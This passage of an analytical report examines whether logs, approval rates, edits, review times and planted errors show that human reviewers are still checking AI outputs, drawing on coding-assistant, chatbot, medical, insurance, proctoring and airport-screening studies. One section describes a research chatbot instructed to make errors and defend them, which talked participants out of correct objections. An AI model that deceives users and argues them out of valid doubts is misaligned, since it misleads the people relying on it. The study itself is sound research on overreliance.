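This could mean that a failure makes people alert and a single success is enough to reassure them. One interviewee described a similar experience outside the experiment, when an AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviewee said this "snapped me out of it".

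However, the evidence is weak, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The 11 cases came from only six people. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. One more fix in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18%, and the difference would then not be statistically significant on a standard test of the counts.

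If the effect is real, it would be hard to sort reviewers into careful and careless ones, because the same reviewer could be careful just after a failed test and careless 15 minutes later. Catalan et al. (2026) also found that participants became less engaged with an agentic coding assistant as their tasks progressed, and focused on getting correct outputs while paying little attention to how the agent produced them. An average over the whole session would hide such changes.

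### Accepting first and reading later

Review time is a fair measure only if people finish reviewing before they accept. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, found that programmers often don't. In the version studied, suggested code appeared in grey and the programmer could press Tab to accept it.

Twenty-one programmers spent up to about 20 minutes on a coding task. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing between each pair of logged events. They chose from 12 states, including checking a suggestion, writing new code and "deferring thought for later", which meant accepting a suggestion intending to check it afterwards. They labelled 3,137 segments.

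When programmers were deferring thought about a suggestion, they accepted it 98% of the time, compared with 34% overall. They went straight on to check the suggestion 53% of the time, although the acceptances alone would look careless in a log. They also edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted in this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. The average checking time for deferred suggestions was 3.25 seconds if the clock stopped at acceptance and 15.21 seconds if it included the checking afterwards, so the shorter measure missed almost four fifths of the checking time.

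There are sensible reasons to review in this order. Accepted code is easier to read because it appears with coloured highlighting. Copilot also sometimes suggested a program line by line, and an early line could depend on a function it had not suggested yet.

Some of the deferred suggestions may never have been properly checked, and those would be real cases of disengagement. The log entry at acceptance is the same whether or not the programmer checks the suggestion later. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes. This would account for later corrections, but a suggestion can also survive because nobody noticed that it was wrong.

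The study did not count missed errors, so it cannot show which states lead to them. Its labels are also poorly suited to separating disengagement from confusion, because none of the 12 states is confusion and the closest to disengagement, "not thinking", also covers being away from the keyboard.

### Pressing Tab on a wrong suggestion

Hutchison and colleagues did record errors, by counting how often students accepted Clover's deliberately misleading lines. They did not tell the students about these attention checks in advance. The strong correlation between failed checks and Tab acceptances partly results from how the two were measured, as described earlier.

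Clover also recorded whether students edited a suggestion immediately after accepting it with Tab. On average, each student left 17.1 accepted suggestions alone and immediately modified another 17.7, or about half. The tool counted a check as failed only if the student accepted the misleading line without immediately changing it, so a student who corrected it a minute later still failed. Hutchison and colleagues call the misleading lines "inconsistent" with the student's goal rather than incorrect, because a student could still turn them into working code.

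Students who viewed suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 people, just short of conventional statistical significance. Average viewing times ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Hutchison and colleagues point out that an experienced student can recognise a bad suggestion instantly, while a novice may need a long time to work out what the line does. A single cut-off for viewing time would therefore misclassify some of the most skilled students as inattentive.

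How often students ran their code was also an ambiguous signal. Those who ran it more often did slightly better on the task (correlation 0.26) but also tended to fail more attention checks. Some of them may have accepted suggestions quickly and relied on running the program to see whether the code worked.

A fairer test than the overall acceptance rate would be to compare how each student treats good and bad suggestions. Take two invented students who each see 90 useful suggestions and 10 misleading ones:

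| Student | Useful lines accepted | Misleading lines accepted | Overall acceptance rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 60% | 0 |
| B | 54 of 90 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 55% | 1.5 |

Their acceptance rates are nearly the same, but A cannot tell the two kinds of suggestion apart and B usually can. Here, d′ treats the rejection of a misleading line as a hit and the rejection of a useful line as a false alarm. (A student may have a good reason to reject a useful line, such as wanting to write the code differently, so some of these false alarms are not mistakes.)

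This comparison would remove the built-in part of the correlation, but would not explain A's score. In a first-year class, a student might accept a line that counts in the wrong direction because they did not look at it or did not understand it. Clover's logs do not separate these two causes.

### Five patterns in conversations with a chatbot

Coding studies leave out much of what people do with AI, such as asking a chatbot for facts or a summary. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong, in such tasks.

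Their approach builds on earlier research with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Rzeszotarski and Kittur proposed "task fingerprinting", which uses a worker's clicks, scrolls and key presses to capture how they did a task. Other researchers then used such traces to predict the quality of the work.

Liu and colleagues gave 77 people a chatbot instructed to make particular errors and defend them. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's version of the article contained 11 errors, and its travel advice contained 20, such as wrong admission prices. For the summary and the trip, the overreliance score was the share of those errors that appeared in the participant's final answer. For the survival ranking, it was how much worse a participant did with the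 chatbot than without it, which partly accounts for differences in ability.

A browser extension logged what participants did on the task page and the chatbot page. The researchers turned each action into 37 numbers describing its type, time, page and details, such as the length of any pasted text. They then cut each session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.

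Next, they trained autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and learn by trying to reconstruct the original. Each window became a list of 64 numbers, and similar sequences of actions received similar lists. A clustering program grouped these lists into 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 of them, and 18 of those came from participants with unusually high or low overreliance scores. Finally, they examined typical windows from these clusters, along with participants' written accounts of their strategies, and described five patterns:

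| Behaviour | Task | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5 to 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1 to 3 times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolling through the task page early on, with pauses |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Consulting it for each item, with 3 to 4 page switches in 10 seconds | Reading its answer, then ranking several items in a row |
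| Moving around the page | Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Precise cursor movements, typing and deleting |
| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | A long pause, then typing and deleting in the chatbot window | Pattern absent |

The first pattern partly results from how the score is calculated, much as the Tab correlation does. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph of the chatbot's travel advice also pastes the errors in it. The score divides the number of errors in someone's answer by the total number the researchers had prepared, so a person who wrote a very short itinerary could score well without checking anything.

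Reading the task first is a more promising sign of good review, because it happens before the person has copied anything. One participant with low overreliance described having a rough outline in mind before using the chatbot. Someone who has already thought about the answer has something to compare the AI's output with. Still, people who know the subject better may form such an outline more easily, so the pattern could partly reflect their knowledge.

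The pauses are the closest these studies come to a sign of confusion. The pattern came from nine people who seemed to doubt the chatbot's ranking and wrote follow-up questions. In one logged question, a participant pointed out that there is no air on the moon. The chatbot then defended its answer, as its instructions required, and the participants ended up trusting it. One participant said they had explained their disagreement and "it convinced me".

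These people noticed a problem and tried to resolve it by asking the system that had made the mistake, so they were not disengaged. If a detector had labelled them as inattentive, an employer might have reminded them to concentrate, when they needed another source of information more. Pauses went with missed errors here and with caught errors in the Python experiment, so the same signal can have opposite meanings when the tool and task change.

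Liu and colleagues discuss other explanations for their patterns. A 15-minute limit may have pushed participants into copying text, people with little motivation may have done the minimum, and novices may not have known enough to spot an error. The clusters group people by what they did, and all of these causes can produce the same actions.

The clusters are also based on less evidence than the volume of data suggests. A 15-minute task contains 841 overlapping 60-second windows, and each one receives the participant's score for the whole task. Neighbouring windows are almost identical, so hundreds of them add little more information than one person's result. One of the quiz clusters came from only seven people. Because every window in a task gets the same score, a careful minute in an otherwise careless session also counts as an example of high overreliance.

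### Predicting for new people

An employer would need a detector that works on reviewers whose data was not used to build it, but neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Hutchison and colleagues tested one. Each team reports associations within a single group of participants, and Dissanayake and colleagues think people differ too much for a universal threshold to work.

Liu and colleagues set aside test data but used it to choose their clusters. They kept a cluster only if its overreliance scores did not differ significantly between the training and test data, and if the two averages were within 0.15 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a reasonable way to discard unstable clusters, but it cannot show that the remaining clusters predict overreliance, because they were kept for agreeing with the test data. A fair test would fix the 18 clusters first and then apply them to a new group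 of people. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model.

Mozannar and colleagues' CUPS study, named after its list of programmer states, came closest to such a test. The researchers trained a model on the logs of 20 of the 21 programmers, used it to identify the states of the remaining one, and repeated this for each programmer. The model chose the correct state 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always choosing the most common state. They attribute the limited accuracy to the small amount of labelled data, and suggest adding information such as cursor movements from screen recordings.

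They had more success using Copilot logs from 535 people to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Acceptance is much easier to study at scale because the software records it every time, whereas a person has to label states of mind by hand. But predicting acceptance does not show whether the programmer was right to accept.

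## What do approval rates, edits and review times show in real workplaces?

Employers usually measure acceptances by the approval rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer accepts. This rate can climb towards 100% because the reviewer has stopped checking or because the AI system is making fewer mistakes.

### Why a rising approval rate is ambiguous

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, h the reviewer's hit rate and f the reviewer's false alarm rate. The reviewer accepts the correct outputs they don't flag, plus the wrong outputs they miss:

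approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − h)

The table applies this to four invented situations.

| Situation | e | h | f | Approval rate | Wrong outputs accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 2% | 94.1% | 10 |
| Reviewer catches half as many errors | 5% | 40% | 2% | 96.1% | 30 |
| AI makes fewer errors | 3% | 80% | 2% | 95.7% | 6 |
| Reviewer rejects at random, unread | 5% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 94.1% | 47 |

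The approval rates in the second and third rows differ by less than half a percentage point, but five times as many errors get through in the second row. The fourth reviewer reads nothing and has the same approval rate as the careful reviewer in the first row.

More data would not fix this, because a lower error rate and a lower hit rate both raise the approval rate, as the formula shows when rearranged as 1 − f − e(h − f). If the AI's error rate fell to about 2.4%, a careful reviewer would have the same 96.1% approval rate as the reviewer who catches half as many errors. Approvals should therefore rise when an employer switches to a better model, even if reviewers' attention doesn't change. Telling the two explanations apart requires some outputs with known errors, such as planted ones.

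Reviewers may also approve outputs they doubt because they can be penalized for disagreeing. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, has an algorithm that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. An employee could read every file closely, disagree with the algorithm and follow it anyway, and the log would show near-perfect agreement.

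### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't tell from the 97% approval rate how often users caught objectionable commands. If users never refuse a good command, e × h in the formula must equal 3%. Perhaps 3% of the commands were objectionable and users refused all of them, or perhaps 20% were objectionable and users refused only 15% of those. The figure for plans shows that users are willing to refuse. But a plan is easier to read than a shell command, and people may reject one because they want something different, not because they found a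 mistake.

Anthropic's interpretation is probably right, because most testers in its own experiment approved a planted dangerous command. (The company was also arguing for replacing these approvals with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise how poor they were.)

The approval rate also depends on which requests still reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Someone who has exempted all the routine commands sees mostly unusual ones, and may refuse a larger share than a colleague who is asked about every command. The colleague's higher approval rate would then look like carelessness. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans, so these logs will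 contain fewer human decisions.

Changes with experience are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. By itself, this looks like growing complacency. But interruptions rose too, from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

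Anthropic infers that users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong as they gain experience. That is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions may occur simply because experienced users no longer approve each step. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. An agent that runs freely also has more time to go wrong before anyone reacts.

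Not every interruption means that someone caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help. Claude assigned these reasons because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. People who reach 750 sessions also probably differ from those who give up after ten. The data are a good reason not to treat automatic approval as proof of inattention, but they don't show that experienced users catch more errors.

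### What edits show

When reviewers can change an output, the log can record what they changed as well as whether they accepted it. Many American doctors now receive AI-written draft replies to patients' messages, which they can send, edit or ignore. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers commonly use edit distance to measure the changes. This is usually the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final version.

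Ranking reviewers by how much they edit can place one who missed a serious error above one who corrected it. Suppose a draft says "Take 50 mg once a day." and the correct dose is 5 mg. One doctor deletes the zero, which prevents a tenfold overdose and has an edit distance of 1. Another changes the draft to "Please take 50 mg once a day. Thanks!", which leaves the overdose in place and has an edit distance of 16.

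A small edit distance may also mean that the draft was good. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, in which researchers judged the AI by comparing its replies with the human ones, which they treated as the standard. An employer who uses the same comparison to judge the doctor has to assume instead that the draft needed changing. Without knowing whether it did, the employer can't tell a diligent doctor with a good draft from a careless one with a bad draft.

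Biro et al. (2025) removed this uncertainty by using drafts with known errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, in which 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-written drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and two missed an emergency (a possible blood clot and a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child).

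Twenty physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient portal messages missed two thirds of the errors on average, and only one dealt with all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, which is seven to nine people per draft. About 13 missed each error, so roughly four to six edited the draft but left the error in. A detector that treated any edit as evidence of careful review would have passed those four to six physicians.

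Sending a draft unedited is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a careful doctor should send a good draft unedited. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the physicians sent the 14 sound drafts unedited. If, for example, they sent 40% of the faulty drafts and 60% of the sound ones unedited, only 16% of the unedited drafts would be faulty, compared with 22% of all the drafts. An unedited draft would then be less likely than average to be faulty, even though the physicians were missing most of the errors.

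The researchers suggest that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention heavy workloads and physicians' tendency to assume that the AI agrees with them. The results fit all of these explanations, but they would also fit a physician who read the draft carefully and didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, so the physicians would not have reported a problem themselves.

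### Drafts that doctors never use

Doctors in real clinics seem to behave very differently. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one trial in live medical records where doctors used 17.5% of the AI-drafted responses. Use rose to 35.8% in a later phase that included nurses. Staff used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

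The physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, whereas doctors at work could ignore a draft and write their own reply. They may have done so because they spotted an error, disliked the tone or never looked at the draft. The comparison therefore doesn't show that doctors are more careful with real patients.

Use also changes with the quality of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts overall. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the instructions it gave the AI. An analyst who didn't know about the new instructions could have concluded from the higher approval rate that staff were becoming less critical.

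The New York system also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that never received a response. The usage rate therefore depends on whether an analyst counts all drafts or only those for messages that staff answered. If staff answered 200 of 1,000 messages and used the AI's draft for 40 of them, they used 4% of all drafts but 20% of the drafts for messages they answered. Most of the drafts counted as rejected would be for messages that didn't need a reply.

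Review times are also hard to interpret. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* studied 122 physicians and found that those with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies than those without, but took about as long to reply. The extra reading time could mean that they were checking the drafts, or only that there was more text on the screen.

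### Whose job was the check?

An approval or an edit at least shows that the reviewer did something. Inaction can be a misleading sign of disengagement, as a case from scientific publishing shows.

In 2022, the publisher Frontiers gave its journal editors an AI tool that flags manuscripts whose ethics need further checking. Either the editor or the publisher's editorial office could resolve a flag. In *Strategic Insights Into Editor Engagement With AI-Assisted Tools*, Waymouth, Slater and colleagues counted an editor as engaged when the editor resolved the flag. By this measure, engagement fell from about 40% of 7,394 checks to 20% of 10,692 between September 2022 and November 2023.

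Some of that fall came from a 45% rise in the number of checks. But editors also resolved about a quarter fewer checks, down from 2,899 to 2,170, so they were doing less.

The researchers surveyed the editors to find out why. Of the 478 who had not engaged with the check on some or all of their manuscripts, 67% said they expected the editorial office to handle it. A third of the editors surveyed did not know the check existed. Another 38 said their manuscripts had no ethics issues requiring action or did not need ethical approval, so at least some may have looked, decided nothing was needed, and still been counted as unengaged.

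These answers need some caution because only 16% of the editors responded to the survey, and "I thought it was someone else's job" is an easy excuse. Even so, an editor who has never heard of a check differs from one who does it carelessly, and Frontiers could help the first more by explaining who is responsible than by monitoring their attention. An analyst should find out whether people know that a review is their job before using a log to judge how well they do it.

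### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The strongest inference from a workplace log concerns doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") process compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify it. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the process picked out claims that didn't match and that company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

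Some of these reviews could have been careful despite the average, but not many. If looking at a patient's file takes at least 30 seconds, at most 4% of cases could have received that long, even if the rest took no time. That would leave at least 288,000 denials without a proper look at the file.

The average may also understate review time, because the clock may not cover the whole review. A doctor who spent two hours reading 50 files and then signed them together in ten seconds would leave only the ten seconds in the log. This can't be the general explanation, because one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the same two months, according to an internal scorecard. Even 40 eight-hour days spent on nothing else would have allowed less than ten seconds per claim.

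The log evidence is strong, and people who knew the system corroborated it. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records, and a former executive who helped create the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

It can't show that the doctors were bored, tired or careless, since by these accounts the company had designed a process in which they didn't need to open the file. It also can't show how many of the denials were wrong. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test until an outside reviewer found the test justified, but one case is little evidence about the other 300,000 denials.

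Cigna disputes much of this. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches billing codes and said it was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The company told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also says that PxDx applies only after a patient has had the treatment, so a denial affects who pays for it.

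In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a lawsuit that patients filed in 2023 continue. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that this promise can't reasonably be read to let an algorithm make the decision while a medical director "pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients allege, could not even oversee the algorithm.

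The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so it made no finding about what the doctors did. It also dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna presented evidence that it had not used the process on their insurance claims.

In its formal response, Cigna (2025) denied the central allegations but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The dispute is ongoing. On October 30, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

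### Why logs are better at ruling a review out

Logs can provide much stronger evidence that a review did not happen than that one did. Reviewing an output requires opening it and spending some minimum time on it. If a complete log shows that a reviewer did neither, the analyst can conclude that no review happened without inferring the reviewer's mental state. A long review time is weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the reviewer may not have spent that time reading.

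Review times are weaker evidence of disengagement when they are long enough for a real review, as other work at Cigna shows. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that the company monitored how long its doctors took over individual cases. Dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Some doctors complained that they could not do a good job in four minutes, and they may well have been right. But four minutes is long enough to read something, so a four-minute review could be a competent decision on a simple case or a careless one on a complicated case.

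One doctor, Debby Day, said managers threatened to fire her for working too slowly while she was finding mistakes in the files. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby. Day corrected the error, which would otherwise have led to a denial. If Day's account is accurate, the time records counted against her partly because she was doing the checking the job required.

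The minimum time also depends on the task, as with the response-time thresholds described earlier, and setting it too high will wrongly flag fast experts. The safest minimum is the shortest time in which anyone could properly review the easiest case, so it will catch only the most extreme behaviour.

Analysts also have to check that the log covers everywhere a review could happen. A reviewer might read an output in an email, on paper or in another program before opening the approval screen. The programmers in the Copilot study often accepted a suggestion first and read it afterwards. In both cases, a logged review time of one second would be accurate but would leave out the time spent reading. The Cigna figures are unusually convincing because the reviewers had too many cases to have read them anywhere, before or after the click.

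## Can planted errors show whether reviewers are still checking?

An organisation can plant errors by adding outputs it knows are wrong to a reviewer's queue. The share that the reviewer flags is a direct measure of their hit rate, while approval rates and review times give only indirect evidence of it.

The hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, so the queue also needs clean items, meaning outputs that somebody has checked and found correct. Unchecked outputs can't serve as clean items, because some of them are wrong and flagging those is correct.

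### Fake cheating alerts in a real queue

The most relevant experiment involved the Duolingo English Test, the remote exam with the copy-typing detector described earlier. When the detector raises an alert, a human proctor watches the test recording and accepts or rejects the alert. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested whether proctors would reject false alerts.

They randomly selected 170 completed tests in which the detector had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. They then attached fake copy-typing alerts and put the tests into the proctors' normal queue without telling them. Between January 30 and February 13, 2025, proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. Yet the same proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy measures, according to Ortmann Lee's (2026) talk about the experiment, *Build AI Systems for Discernment,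 Not Approval*.

Duolingo revised the proctors' guidelines on March 28, and the researchers repeated the experiment in the second half of July with 170 different tests. They also looked at how often proctors rejected alerts that the detector had raised in ordinary work.

| Share of alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts, all test takers | 50% | 71% |
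| Fake alerts, Western test takers | 68% | 87% |
| Fake alerts, Chinese test takers | 18% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Indian test takers | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

Rejecting a fake alert counts as a hit. If every genuine alert were correct, rejecting one would count as a false alarm. In that case, d′ would have risen from 1.34 to 1.68 and c would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.29, meaning that the proctors had become both better at telling fake alerts from genuine ones and more willing to reject alerts.

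But some genuine alerts are wrong, because the detector sometimes flags honest people. Belzak and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the extra rejections let cheats through or cleared innocent test takers. If a quarter of the genuine alerts were wrong, for example, proctors who rejected only 9% of all genuine alerts must have upheld at least 64% of the wrong ones.

### What the instructions changed

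The original guidelines listed irregular typing patterns among the examples of suspicious behaviour that proctors should look for in the video. A proctor who noticed uneven typing could therefore uphold a fake alert while following the rules. In the revised guidelines, Duolingo replaced that example with the presence of an external resource and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw no suspicious behaviour. It did not change the detector or the screen.

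Ortmann Lee interprets the original result as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. That may well be part of the explanation, and a clear demand for evidence could have made deferential proctors look harder. But a manager who had used the first experiment to identify inattentive proctors would have blamed individuals for a problem that new wording partly fixed.

The differences by nationality also suggest that inattention is not the whole explanation. A proctor who had stopped watching the videos would probably accept fake alerts about Western and Chinese test takers equally often. Belzak and colleagues suggest a mismatch between the proctors, 70% of whom came from the Americas or Europe, and the people they were judging. Each group had only 15 to 30 test takers. Only the rise for Chinese test takers was statistically significant, and in July proctors were still significantly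 less likely to reject fake alerts about Indian test takers than about Western ones.

The new guidelines may not have caused all of the improvement. The two experiments were five months apart, the test's design had changed, and no comparison group of proctors kept the old guidelines. Proctors could also have become more experienced. Randomly assigning half of them to the new guidelines and half to the old during the same fortnight would have ruled out most of these other explanations.

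The fake alerts may also have been easier to reject than the detector's real mistakes. They were made from tests with very low detector scores, typically corresponding to a 0.2% chance of copying. When the detector mistakenly flags an honest person, it is because their typing looks like copying, and they may look suspicious on video too.

### Fake guns in real suitcases

Airports have used planted errors for at least two decades. Their technique, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had inserted one. The software also alerts screeners when they miss a fake. In the European Union, a screener whose hit rate falls below a threshold has to take extra training.

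Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, checked whether these hit rates measure anything stable about a person by comparing each screener's hit rate on even-numbered days with their rate on odd-numbered days. Among 333 people screening cabin bags, where one bag in 50 contained a fake, the correlation between the two rates was only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 people screening checked luggage, it was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

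The cabin fakes were probably too easy. Nearly everyone caught nearly all of them, so chance produced most of the differences between people. The cabin software also inserted each fake into whatever bag came next, which made the difficulty vary. The checked-luggage system used complete images prepared by experts, and half of them were clean, so it could also measure false alarms. The cabin system would have recorded a screener who spotted a real knife as raising an alarm when no fake was present.

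In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues later analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners at one airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The airport needed an average of 125 planted threats per screener in a six-month period to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance. It needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum the researchers recommend before a score has consequences for an individual, and 481 for 0.9.

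Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 planted threats in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because more and more screeners scored close to 100%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had just seen the same images too many times.

Screeners' scores on the fakes predicted their performance on real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through security. A screener whose hit rate on fakes was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, which was lower than their hit rate on fakes. The planted threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but an airport that used the scores to estimate how many real items its staff catch would overestimate the number.

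### Rare errors are easier to miss

Airports also plant threats because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations in the criterion. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The effect differs from the classic vigilance decrement because it occurs even when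 the image stays on screen until the person finishes with it.

When targets are rare, people also decide faster that none is present, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. If an AI system starts making fewer mistakes, its reviewers may therefore speed up and catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, even if they are as diligent as before.

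Planting errors changes the same balance. If 1% of outputs are wrong and an organisation makes one item in 50 a planted error, the share of wrong items in the queue roughly triples. Reviewers may then catch more real errors than they did before. That is good for safety, but the organisation can't assume the hit rate will stay the same if it stops planting. Where 10% of outputs are already wrong, the same planting raises the share only to about 12% and probably changes behaviour much less.

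Planted errors may not help reviewers catch different kinds of errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. When all the planted targets were one letter, students found more of that letter in the real trials but not more of the other. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter they saw planted most often, but did not inspect more of the display.

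An organisation that planted only wrong figures might therefore train its reviewers to spot wrong figures without making them any better at noticing missing information. Missing information may be especially easy to overlook. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Human reviewers may miss different kinds of errors, but a test set without omissions would not show whether they do.

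It is less clear whether planted targets sharpen people's judgement or just make them readier to flag. Becker and colleagues found more hits without more false alarms, but false alarms were so rare in their experiments that a small increase in readiness to flag would have been hard to detect. Chen and Howe raised the share of targets from 4% to 44% in simulated breast screening. In their more realistic experiment, hits and false alarms both rose, while d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. An organisation that planted errors without including items known to be clean could measure the rise in hits but not the rise in false alarms.

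Telling reviewers the result after every item could make them miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted more when they received feedback on every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted targets, which made targets seem more common than they were.

### How many planted errors are enough?

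Suppose a manager wants to know whether a reviewer's hit rate has fallen from p₁ to p₂. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of planted errors needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 planted errors before and another 80 after. If one item in 50 is a planted error, the reviewer has to handle about 4,000 items in each period.

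| Fall in hit rate | Planted errors per period | Items per period, at one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 | about 14,500 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 | about 4,000 |
| 80% to 40% | about 20 | about 1,000 |

Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day would take 40 working days to review 4,000, so the comparison would come far too late to help during a single afternoon of poor reviewing. Planting errors more often would speed it up, but it would also change the reviewer's expectations more and take more of their time.

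A single score is imprecise too. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%, so a colleague who catches 13 of 20 could easily be just as good. The formula also assumes that the errors are equally difficult in both periods. The silent defects in the Python experiment varied widely in difficulty, and a harder batch of planted errors could be mistaken for a sharp drop in attention.

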